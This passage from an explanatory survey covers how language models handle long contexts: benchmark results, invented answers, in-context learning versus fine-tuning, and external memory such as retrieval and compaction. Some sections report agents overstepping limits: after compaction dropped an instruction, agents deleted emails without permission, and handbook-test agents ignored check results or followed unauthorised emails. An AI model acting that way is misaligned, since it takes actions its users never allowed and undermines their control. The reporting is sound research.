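Overflow would also affect some tasks more than others. Losing the middle of a text removes any fact planted there, but a long series of labelled examples still has plenty left at both ends. GPT-5.2 shows this pattern. When the range extended to a million tokens, its average on MRCR fell from 88.2 to 47.3, while it still scored 98.0 on sorting items from examples. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts a million tokens, shows nearly the same pattern. Its MRCR average fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while it scored 98.3 on the sorting task.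 Its MRCR average between 128,000 and a million tokens works out to only about 45. Finding one exact item among near-copies evidently gets harder with length even for a model that receives the whole text.

The overall scores understate the decline because a third of each score comes from the realistic questions, which do not change with the range. On the basic operations alone, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 13%, GPT-5.5 lost 12% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 31%. DeepSeek's compressed cache and sparse attention may reduce its model's accuracy at long context lengths, but this comparison can't confirm that because the models also differ in training and the other developers do not publish how their attention works.

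Models that are good at finding planted items are not always good at practical tasks. Across the 26 models at 128,000 tokens, the rank correlation between MRCR and code understanding was only 0.07, so a programmer would learn little from a model's MRCR score about how well it reads a large body of code. GPT-5.2 ranked third on the basic operations and twelfth on the practical tasks, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth and sixth. Code scores also declined less with length than most others, perhaps because understanding a function often depends on a few nearby lines.

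Models that reason before answering tended to lose less. Eleven of the fifteen reasoning models lost less than 25% overall, while the models that don't reason lost about 20% to 60%. This agrees with the higher figures for reasoning in Epoch AI's data. It may be because a reasoning model can copy the relevant passages into its notes and work from those. But the reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

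For most context lengths, each task has about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and small differences between neighbouring lengths mean little. The benchmark is entirely in English. Language models generated its long conversations, which may give similar models an advantage.

### Invented answers

When a model fails to find information, making up an answer is worse for the user than admitting the failure. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), of the company Kamiwaza AI, tested how often 35 models with publicly available weights invent answers about documents placed in their context. The models processed about 172 billion tokens in total.

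Roig filled a database with fictional people, organisations and facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. The correct answer to every question was therefore known in advance, so no human or AI judge had to grade the responses. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, while others required counting, adding or comparing across many. The rest were trick questions about people or things that did not exist, or about details missing from a particular document.

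Overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28 points and GLM 4.7 lost only 3, while one very small and inaccurate model improved slightly. Llama 3.1 405B scored 58% at 128,000 tokens, while a Qwen model about a hundredth of its size scored 79% at 32,000. A small model could therefore be more accurate than a much larger one if it was given a shorter input.

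The 10.4-point loss covers all errors, including failures to find or combine facts. Roig attributes much of the loss to invention, but the figures for individual models suggest a smaller role. The median rise in the rate of invented answers was only about 2.7 points, and seven of the 26 models invented less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Trap questions made up about a third of the total, judging by how the scores combine, so invention can explain only a small part of the typical loss up to 128,000 tokens.

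The problem was worse at 200,000 tokens. The eleven models that supported this length scored an average of 23.9 points lower than at 32,000 tokens, and all of them invented answers to more than 10% of the trap questions. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 72% at 200,000. Roig tested models only at lengths they natively supported, so the inputs did not overflow their context windows. GLM 4.7 also deteriorated sharply at 200,000 tokens, which suggests that truncated input was not the only cause of its collapse in Huang and colleagues' tests.

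Some models that are good at finding facts also often invent them. With 32,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but it also invented answers to about half of the trap questions, which had no answer in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air found facts about as well and invented answers to only about 3% of the trap questions. Needle tests miss this difference because they only include questions whose answers are in the text.

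Long contexts also caused some models to repeat themselves endlessly, more often at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At 128,000 tokens, 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses at temperature zero ran on until the software cut them off, compared with 2% at temperature one, where the choice is more random. Many firms use temperature zero because they expect it to be more reliable.

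Roig ran the experiments around the end of 2025 and tested no proprietary models, so the rates do not describe GPT-6 Astra or the current Claude models. The reported scores come from each model's best temperature, which makes them somewhat optimistic. More importantly, longer contexts contained more documents, so counting questions could involve more items. Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 61% on counting questions between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, but only from 93% to 82% on questions about a single document. Some of the larger drop may come from having more items to count.

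### Why accuracy falls with length

Many developers call the general decline "context rot". Its causes are hard to separate because adding text usually brings in more passages that resemble the right one and more tokens that compete for attention, while also moving the evidence to positions that may have been rare in training.

A **distractor** is a passage that looks relevant but isn't. The eight poems in MRCR are distractors for one another, and models had much more trouble finding one of them than finding one odd sentence in unrelated text. In ordinary use, an old version of a contract is a distractor for the current one, and a longer file is likely to contain more old versions. Distractors are probably the best-supported cause, though they have more to do with the text's content than its length.

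Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tried to isolate the effect of context length. They kept a passage of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer and added unrelated passages before it, up to 2,048 tokens in total. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57% on questions that need one fact, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that need facts from several documents.

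Guessing could also explain the larger drop. The team built the short passage around the answer, so the passage may have omitted the other facts that the question needed. The model could often guess the answer from that passage alone because there were few candidates. Adding passages from other questions would add candidates and make guessing harder. The texts were also very short by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens at a million tokens.

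**Attention spread over more tokens.** The attention weights always add up to 1, so every extra token takes some weight from the rest. Suppose one relevant token has a score g higher than each of n other tokens, all of which score the same. Its weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n}$$

If g is 10, the relevant token gets 92% of the attention among 2,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. But g only has to rise by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length to keep that share the same, and training could teach a model to sharpen its scores by that much. Models can therefore learn to overcome the spreading of attention, at least when the relevant token stands out.

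Dhara and Sheth propose a cruder version, in which the relevant passage gets attention in proportion to its share of the text. In their experiment, that share fell to an eighth, but accuracy on the easier questions fell by only a tenth. They did not measure attention, but their results suggest that the model picked out the relevant passage much better than it would have if attention were proportional.

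*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle of a long set, GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse than with no documents. One plausible reason is that instructions usually come first and questions last, so models learn to give more weight to both ends.

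These results are for models from 2023. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on MRCR up to 512,000 tokens, which it could hardly do if it often missed items in the middle. A weaker bias against the middle might still affect tasks in which the relevant passage is harder to recognise.

A model may perform well at 100,000 tokens and poorly at 200,000 because it was trained on too little text of the longer length. Long texts are scarce, and developers such as DeepSeek leave the longest sequences until late in training. The sudden collapse of GLM 4.6 fits this explanation, as does the large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI has not published what it changed. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on different amounts of long text, but DeepSeek and OpenAI have not published such a comparison for these models.

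Du and colleagues (2025) found that length alone can reduce accuracy, even when the model retrieves all the relevant evidence perfectly. Accuracy still fell when they replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and when they blocked the model from attending to the irrelevant text at all. Distractors and diluted attention can't explain the loss when attention is blocked. The main remaining explanation is the distance between the evidence and the question, and the effect of distance may again depend on what the model was trained to do. They tested earlier models, so the effect may be smaller now.

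They also found that having the model recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem partly restores its accuracy, because it then has a short text to work from. Adding the missing information to the context and trying again is therefore a fair test for a memory failure only if the context is short. A model that fails with the right fact somewhere among 500,000 tokens might succeed if the same fact were on a single page.

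## Learning from material in the context

A model that finds the right passage in a long text still has to use it. For example, an agent with a company handbook in its context must apply the rules to cases the handbook doesn't mention, just as a new employee must.

### Learning from examples

Suppose a prompt contains four lines: "3 blim = 6", "5 blim = 10", "3 dax = 4" and "5 dax = 6", and then ends with "8 dax =". A capable model will answer 9. None of the lines contains that answer, so the model has to work out that "dax" means adding one. Having two lines for each word helps because a single line can fit more than one rule. "3 blim = 6" fits both doubling and adding three, and "5 blim = 10" rules out adding three.

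A precise definition of in-context learning compares the same model with and without the examples. Let θ be the weights, D the examples, x a new question that is not among them, and A the average accuracy over many such questions:

$$\text{gain from context} = A\big[p_\theta(y \mid D, x)\big] - A\big[p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer y, and the weights are the same in both terms. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of material, in this case D, which changes the weights from θ to θ′. The model then answers with the weights θ′ and without D in the prompt.

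This definition covers both linking a word to an operation the model can already perform and acquiring a new operation. The lines about "blim" only require linking, since a model can already double a number. Acquiring a new operation would be closer to what people usually mean by learning, but it is hard to demonstrate because nobody has a full list of what a model learned in training.

Since GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning famous, it has been unclear whether examples in the context teach a model a new ability or help it use one it already has. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with as many as fitted in its 2,048-token window, usually between ten and a hundred. Its accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from 34% with no examples to 80% with a full set. A few dozen sums are hardly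 enough to teach addition from nothing, so they probably helped GPT-3 use an ability it already had in part.

Longer context windows let researchers put hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, and Bertsch and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that on many tasks, accuracy on new items kept rising as they added examples. Bertsch and colleagues found that the gain came mainly from having more examples that resembled the item in question, not from combining many examples into a better general rule.

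### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2024) used it to test how well models learn from a text. They gave models a 500-page grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, then scored the translations by how many short sequences of letters they shared with a correct one. Google repeated the test with Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, and reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

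Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) criticised this evidence in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each, and the person who provided the human comparison was not fluent and also rated the translations, including their own. More importantly, the book mixes explanations of grammar with more than a thousand translated example sentences, and the earlier work hadn't tested the two separately. Aycock and colleagues did, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and a similar score that also accounts for word order.

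| Material in the prompt | Approximate length (words) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Translated sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A few translated sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

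A gloss labels each word of a sentence with its meaning and grammatical role. When translating into Kalamang, Gemini scored only 0.7 points higher with the whole book than with the glossed sentences, which is not a significant difference. Giving it 800 words of example sentences worked better than giving it the whole book, and a small translation model that the team fine-tuned on the book's sentence pairs came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book. When translating into English, Gemini scored slightly lower with the whole book than with the translated material alone.

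So the gain came almost entirely from the translated sentences. The grammar could still have been useful, since glosses are a compact form of grammatical information. When the team also asked Gemini to pick the genuine Kalamang sentence over a version with its words in the wrong order, a standardised list of the language's features, such as its usual word order, helped more than the whole book, although the list was about two-thirds as long. Gemini could apparently use grammar as a list of facts but got little from hundreds of pages of prose written for linguists. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a cheaper model from 2024, and a current model might get more from the explanations.

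### Learning from unfamiliar documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University in China, is the broadest test of learning from documents. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that is unlikely to have appeared in models' training data, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for an invented product. They also wrote 1,899 tasks based on these contexts, spending around 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Inputs average about 10,000 tokens. A model given the tasks without the documents solved fewer than 1% of them.

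One context is the programming manual for a fleet of delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command. But its safe alternative left out the airspace request that the manual requires, and it didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination.

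GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. The models did worst on tasks that required them to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average. Having GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score by only 2.5 points.

Most of the failed answers ignored something in the context or misapplied it, and many did both. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failures involved ignored material and 60% to 66% involved misapplied material. The better models ignored material less often but misapplied it about as often. At least a third of failures also broke formatting instructions, but those errors are not much evidence about learning.

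These scores understate how many requirements the models meet, because an answer counts only if it meets every requirement, and each task has 16.6 on average. If a model met each requirement independently with the same probability, a success rate of 23.7% would correspond to meeting about 92% of them. This is only a rough guide because real errors cluster. An AI judge also marks the answers, and if it wrongly failed 1% of requirements, about 15% of perfect answers would fail. *CL-bench* therefore shows that models are unreliable at applying a whole body of new rules at once, though they may still learn most of the rules.

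Reorganising the material doesn't seem to help much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods on the benchmark and found limited gains over giving the model the full context. It also checked about 17,500 requirements and traced 95.5% to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements. In terms of the rough test for a memory failure, the models already had the information they needed and still failed.

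Training helps more. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the AllSpark Team took about 3,500 public documents and had a model change their names and numbers, so that remembered facts would give wrong answers. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored almost zero after the team rewrote the standard. The team kept only questions that a strong model could answer with the document and mostly couldn't answer without it. Training on about 10,000 of these raised the *CL-bench* score of a model with 35 billion weights from 13.7% to 22.8%, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for meeting requirements, raised it to 24.6%. A model from the same family with 2.4 trillion weights scored 23.9%.

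Some of that gain may come from familiarity with this style of test, because the team chose documents to match the benchmark's categories and wrote requirements of the same type. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses messy material such as group chats, the small model improved only from 8.4% to 13.8%. The AllSpark Team reports best scores of 27.6% on *CL-bench* and 21.5% on *CL-bench Life*, both from Tencent's Hy4-preview. Its comparison includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

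### Following a handbook while working

An agent has to keep applying what it has read while it acts. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Each task changes the rules that matter, such as who may approve a dismissal, so an agent can't rely on a typical policy. Programs check the result, including whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have. In one task, an agent has to schedule three exit interviews in a calendar with 283 events, and it fails unless the calendar ends up with exactly 286.

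Claude Fable 5 did best in the original study, meeting every criterion in 36.2% of attempts. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leading scores. Some agents lost details of the rules during long tasks. Others carried out a required check and then acted against its result, or followed a colleague's email when the handbook gave them no authority to do so. Better memory of the handbook would not obviously fix the last two failures.

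Scores have risen quickly since. In a later leaderboard on its *DAYJOB* page, Surge AI, which made the benchmark, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 52.3%. The handbooks are at most about 79,000 tokens long, so larger context windows can't account for the improvement. The newer models are presumably better at using what they read, or at office work in general.

### The same material in the context or in the weights

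*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared the two ways of learning by either placing invented facts in the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuning the model on them.

One experiment used facts of the form "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and tested whether a model could pick the right name when given the description. With the whole dataset in its context, the model was almost always right, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong. Guessing among the four names offered would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse because the training data also included other celebrities whose descriptions came before their names, and it kept choosing those names.

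The usual explanation is that fine-tuning makes each token more probable given the tokens before it. A sentence that begins with a name therefore trains the model to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. When the sentence is in the context, the model can find the description by attention and read the name beside it, so the order of the name and description matters much less.

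Simple deductions gave a similar result. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it follows that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning produced some correct conclusions, but having the statements in the context produced many more. The team then built a larger set of facts from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the words with invented ones. Having the material in the context still worked better overall, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right here, perhaps because other facts in the material pointed to the same answers. When the material gave only one fact about a category and everything else had to be deduced from it, having the material in the context hardly helped.

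The advantage of context also depends on the model and on how the trainer prepares the material. On some tests, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the material in its context than after fine-tuning on it. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out inferences from the material and added them to the training data, fine-tuning often did better than context. Training on the unaltered text is a weak way to learn from it, like reading a textbook once without doing the exercises.

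Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning instead had the advantage with a different kind of material, artificial languages. In these languages, hidden rules determine which strings of symbols are grammatical. Eighteen open models were given up to 1,024 correct strings, either in the context or through fine-tuning, and then tested on whether they gave higher probability to new correct strings than to altered ones. Fine-tuning's advantage was limited to the language the models had learned, and the two methods did equally well on related languages. Results from in-context learning also varied with the model's size and the symbols the language used. The largest model had only 13 billion weights, and a larger one might do better from context.

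Together, the two studies suggest that models use stated facts more flexibly when the facts are in context, but learn unstated patterns better through training. The studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is loose.

A model loses what it learned from context when the session ends, because its parameters θ don't change. Gemini handled the celebrity facts almost perfectly, but it would not have access to them in the next conversation. A fine-tuned model keeps what it learned until further training overwrites it, even if it generalises badly.

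### Whether a large enough context could replace learning on the job

If a context could hold everything an employee saw and did in six months, a model that read it might do the job as well as one that had learned from the work. Some people in the field treat long context and learning on the job as the same problem. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) gave this view theoretical support by showing that attention layers can carry out steps of gradient descent, the method that trains the weights, on examples in the context. Researchers dispute whether ordinary language models do anything like this.

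Evidence suggests that models learn declarative knowledge (facts and events) fairly well from context. They answer questions about invented people almost perfectly when the information is in context. On *CL-bench*, which is marked very strictly, they solve about a quarter of tasks with the documents provided and almost none without them. An agent with good records could plausibly know as much about a firm's customers and past decisions as a long-serving employee, if the usable context were long enough.

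The evidence on skill is weaker and less favourable to learning from context. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation, and tested the model on combinations of rules it had not seen together. With few examples, the model did better when they were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the context changed performance very little, while fine-tuning on more examples kept improving it, much as practice improves people's skills. The team calls these results preliminary, and the 2024 work with thousands of examples did find continued gains from context, though mostly because the added examples included closer matches to the test questions.

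Written procedures can replace some practice. *SkillsBench* (2026) gave agents short, carefully prepared guides to particular kinds of work and found that success rates rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points over 87 tasks. But guides that the models wrote for themselves lowered performance by 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey that discusses the same benchmark. A model that can't write useful guides for itself can't easily build up skill through notes. The survey also reports that guides of moderate length raised performance by 18.8 points and exhaustive ones lowered it by 2.9, which is evidence against simply keeping everything in the context.

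Keeping past work in the context competes with more elaborate systems. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve over sequences of related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning ranks first of twelve systems, with an average reward of 0.196, just ahead of the same model in Anthropic's coding agent at 0.185. Neither system changes its weights, so the result doesn't show how in-context learning compares with training.

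Using a skill from the context also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to attend to the examples and apply the rule from them every time, whereas training does most of that work once. Dorovatas and colleagues give this as one reason to update the weights occasionally. They also argue that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work, but they offer no experiment to show where that limit lies.

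Supporters of long contexts can reasonably reply that developers have barely trained models for this. Books and PDFs seldom show someone failing at a task, getting feedback and doing better next time, so a model has few chances to learn how to improve from such a record. The AllSpark Team's results fit this view, because a fairly small amount of training made its model much better at using documents. But those documents already contained the rules, which an employee often has to discover by trial and error. A fairer test would be to train a model on long records of attempts and corrections, then give it an unfamiliar kind of work. With all its earlier attempts in the context, the model should do clearly better on its hundredth attempt than on its tenth.

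## How memory outside the model works

An agent's record of a hundred attempts may be far longer than its context window. The harness then has to store most of the record elsewhere and choose what the model sees at each step. Developers do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much someone must decide before knowing what the model will need.

### Retrieval

A retrieval system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. It splits each document into passages of perhaps 500 tokens. A small neural network then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores these embeddings in an index that links each one to its passage.

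When a question arrives, the same network embeds it. The software then compares the question's embedding q with each passage's embedding p, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The retrieval system copies the best matches, say ten passages, into the model's context. The software company's 420 million tokens of documents would make 840,000 passages of 500 tokens each. An index that stores a thousand 2-byte numbers for each passage would take about 1.7 GB. The model would then read 5,000 tokens instead of 420 million.

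This resembles attention, with its queries and keys, except that the model can't use anything the search leaves out. Keyword search is an older alternative that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It works well for names and error codes but badly when the question and the passage use different words, so many systems combine the two methods. Splitting a document into passages can also separate details that a search needs. A passage that begins "It fails on Windows" is hard to find if the program's name is in the previous passage. An agent can partly make up for a bad search by reading the results and searching again with better words.

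### Paging between context and storage

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) treats the context window like RAM. It moves text between the context and a database, much as an operating system moves data between RAM and disk, and the model issues many of the commands.

The context has three parts: fixed instructions, a small block of working notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. The software also saves every message in a database. When the context is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning so that the model can save anything important. When the context is full, the software removes older messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and merges them into a running summary at the front of the queue. The model can still search the database for the removed messages, and it gets the results a page at a time so that they don't overflow the context.

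In one test, GPT-4 answered questions about five earlier conversations. It got 32.1% right with a summary of them and 92.5% with MemGPT, which could search the full text. The gap shows how much the summary left out. But with about a dozen messages per conversation, and the MemGPT paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five would take about 3,000 tokens and fit in GPT-4's 8,192-token context window. It would have been fairer to compare MemGPT with GPT-4 given the full text in its context.

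### Note files and saved facts

Note files are a simpler form of memory. The harness gives the model commands to list, read and write files in a folder, and usually loads one short main file at the start of each session. The model opens other files when their names look relevant. Some harnesses also prompt the model to write notes. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes testing software that by default warns the model to save notes before the harness shortens its context.

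Other systems take notes automatically. *ThinkFlow* (2026) describes Mem0, which first extracts facts from a conversation, then decides for each one whether to add it, change or delete an existing entry, or ignore it. If a user says a deadline has moved from Friday to Monday, the second step should replace the old entry. If it fails to connect the new fact to the old entry, both dates stay in the store.

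According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on saved facts, past chats, stored files, the user's custom instructions and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The newer version of memory continually updates a broad summary of the user, while the older one keeps separate entries. ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when doing so seems likely to improve the answer. Users can correct the summary, delete saved memories, turn memory off, or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source.

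While a user chats, Claude's memory feature saves separate topics, such as the user's job, projects and preferred way of working, which Claude can use from the next conversation on. The older version, which some firms still have, summarises past chats every 24 hours. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their past chats, which it does by retrieval. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion unless the user opts in, and never saves government ID numbers or immigration status. Users can edit or delete each topic, pause the feature or erase everything. Each project has a separate memory.

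Deleting a conversation in either product can leave behind a memory that came from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact may have to delete it in several places.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces most of an agent's context with a summary. The harness counts tokens as the agent works, and when the count passes a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the window, it prompts a model to summarise the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. It then starts a fresh context with the summary, and the agent continues from there. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude writes the summary on the company's servers. OpenAI offers a version with encrypted output, so developers can't check what it kept.

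Compaction typically removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and the content that survives can vary from run to run. Two different histories can produce the same summary, as *KVMem* (2026) points out, so no summary can be relied on to answer every later question. A fixed-size state cannot copy every text for the same reason.

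Suppose a job produces 10 million tokens in a 200,000-token window, and each summary takes up 10,000 tokens. Each compaction makes room for 190,000 new tokens, so the job needs about 53 compactions. If a fact from the start of the job survives each one with probability 0.98, its chance of surviving them all is

$$0.98^{53} \approx 0.34$$

A fact from halfway through has a better chance of surviving, about 59%. These chances depend heavily on the survival rate. A fact from the start has a 59% chance if the rate is 0.99, but only 7% if it is 0.95. A million-token window would need only about ten compactions, which would raise that fact's chance to 82% if the rate stays at 0.98. The rate might fall, however, because each summary would have to condense five times as much text.

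The calculation assumes that compactions are independent, so a fact that has survived fifty of them is no more likely to survive the next than a new fact. Real summaries probably don't work like that, since a model that keeps a fact once because it is important is likely to keep it again. In the extreme case, the first compaction removes 2% of facts and the rest are permanent, so a fact has a 98% chance of surviving all 53.

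Real agents seem to fall between these cases. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from scratch under three rules, including a ban on internet access, that appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary kept about 69% of the rules, the tenth 36% and the thirtieth 12%. If each compaction independently had a 69% chance of keeping each rule, only about 3% would remain after ten. Differences between models probably explain part of the gap between 36% and 3%, because GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

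A rate of 0.98 looks too high for minor details. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about 1/37 of their length. It could then answer only 8 of 20 questions about them. To the other 12, it replied that it no longer had the answer instead of inventing one.

### Instructions that disappear

Losing an instruction can be worse than losing a fact, because the agent may carry on confidently without it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for permission before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions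 to 13, so forgetting was not the only cause.

In wider tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. But these tests used mostly smaller models and often placed the constraint in a long text made of unrelated conversations. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of the descriptions of what to build and 36% of the instructions about how to work. That difference makes sense if models write summaries mainly to continue the task.

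A stored log changes the calculation, because a fact still exists after the summary drops it. Let s be the chance that the fact is in the summary and r the chance that the agent finds it in the log when it is needed and missing from the summary:

$$\text{chance of having the fact} = s + (1-s)\,r$$

With s at 0.34 and r at 0.9, this is 93%. Unlike s, r doesn't necessarily shrink with each compaction. But an agent that has lost an instruction may have no reason to look for it, so r could be close to zero for the instructions that matter most. Copying these instructions into every new context is safer. Wang and colleagues built a separate program that extracts constraints and attaches them to the summary, and over 90% of the constraints survived.

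Salle and colleagues found that saving the full log to disk worked no better than ordinary summaries. With the log, GPT-5.3-Codex's score at reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agents could already reread their own work in files, so the log had less to add. A log might help more when a user gives instructions throughout a session, but the team did not test that.

### Recursive Language Models

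In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) describe a harness that stores the input as a variable in a running Python program instead of summarising it. The harness gives the model the input's length and instructions for accessing it, and may also show it a short sample. The model then writes code to search the text or split it up. The code can also send a piece to another language model with a question about it, and save the reply in a new variable. Only a limited amount of printed output returns to the main model's context, up to 20,000 characters per step in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026). The process ends when the main model gives an answer or names the variable that contains it.

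In one task, the input was a list of 787 trivia questions, each with the ID number of the user who asked it. Qwen3-Coder had to list every pair of users who had both asked certain types of question, but the list did not label the types. It used separate model calls to classify the questions in batches of 100. Ordinary code then found 131 matching users and produced all 8,515 pairs, which would have been very laborious for a model to write out itself. But Qwen3-Coder kept redoing the work, and finally typed a wrong answer instead of returning the list it had built.

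GPT-5 did better as the main model, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering the calls. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

| Method | Research questions over 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens) | Counting types of question (131,000 tokens) | Listing pairs of users (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in context | 0 (too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
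| Agent with keyword search | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Repeated compaction | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Coding agent, input in a file | 94.0 (no cost given) | 52.0 (no cost given) | 4.8 (no cost given) |
| Recursive, without calls to other models | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, with calls | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

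On the research questions, an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file did slightly better than the recursive system. Most of the gain on these questions seems to come from keeping the input outside the context and letting the model search it. Calls to other models helped more when the answer depended on nearly every line. When those calls could make further calls, up to three levels deep, the score on pairs rose to 76.0.

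Costs varied widely around the averages. The median recursive run cost less than the median direct call to GPT-5, but a few runs continued for a very long time without finding an answer. In a small replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), one level of recursive calls raised DeepSeek V3.2's score on the counting task from 0% to 42.1%. On a simple needle test, however, recursion lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Each condition had only 20 questions, but a slowdown that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A harness should probably use recursion only when a direct answer is likely to fail.

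### What must be decided in advance

All these methods except plain compaction leave some choices until the model knows what it needs.

| Method | Decided in advance | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | How to split and index the documents | What to search for and which results to use |
| MemGPT | What to keep in the working notes | Which old messages to look up |
| Note files | What to write down | Which files to open |
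| Saved user facts | Which facts to save | Whether a fact is relevant |
| Compaction without a log | What to keep | Nothing that the summary dropped |
| Recursive Language Models | Only that the input must be stored | How to split, search and read it |

A model that waits for a question before looking through its records must search or read them again each time. It can avoid repeating that work by writing a note. The explanation of the git bug is worth writing down because the agent will need it every time it touches that code. An agent can't predict every detail that might matter, so on a long project it needs a full log as well as notes.

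### How external memory fails

**Missed retrieval** happens when the right text is in the store but doesn't reach the context. A search may rank it too low, as when a question about "staff leaving" misses a policy on "termination". The agent may also never search, because nothing in its context suggests there is anything to find. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory blindness". It leads to a slightly worse answer but no error message, so developers may have to search detailed logs for the cause. Always keeping a short list of stored topics in the context would make memory blindness less likely.

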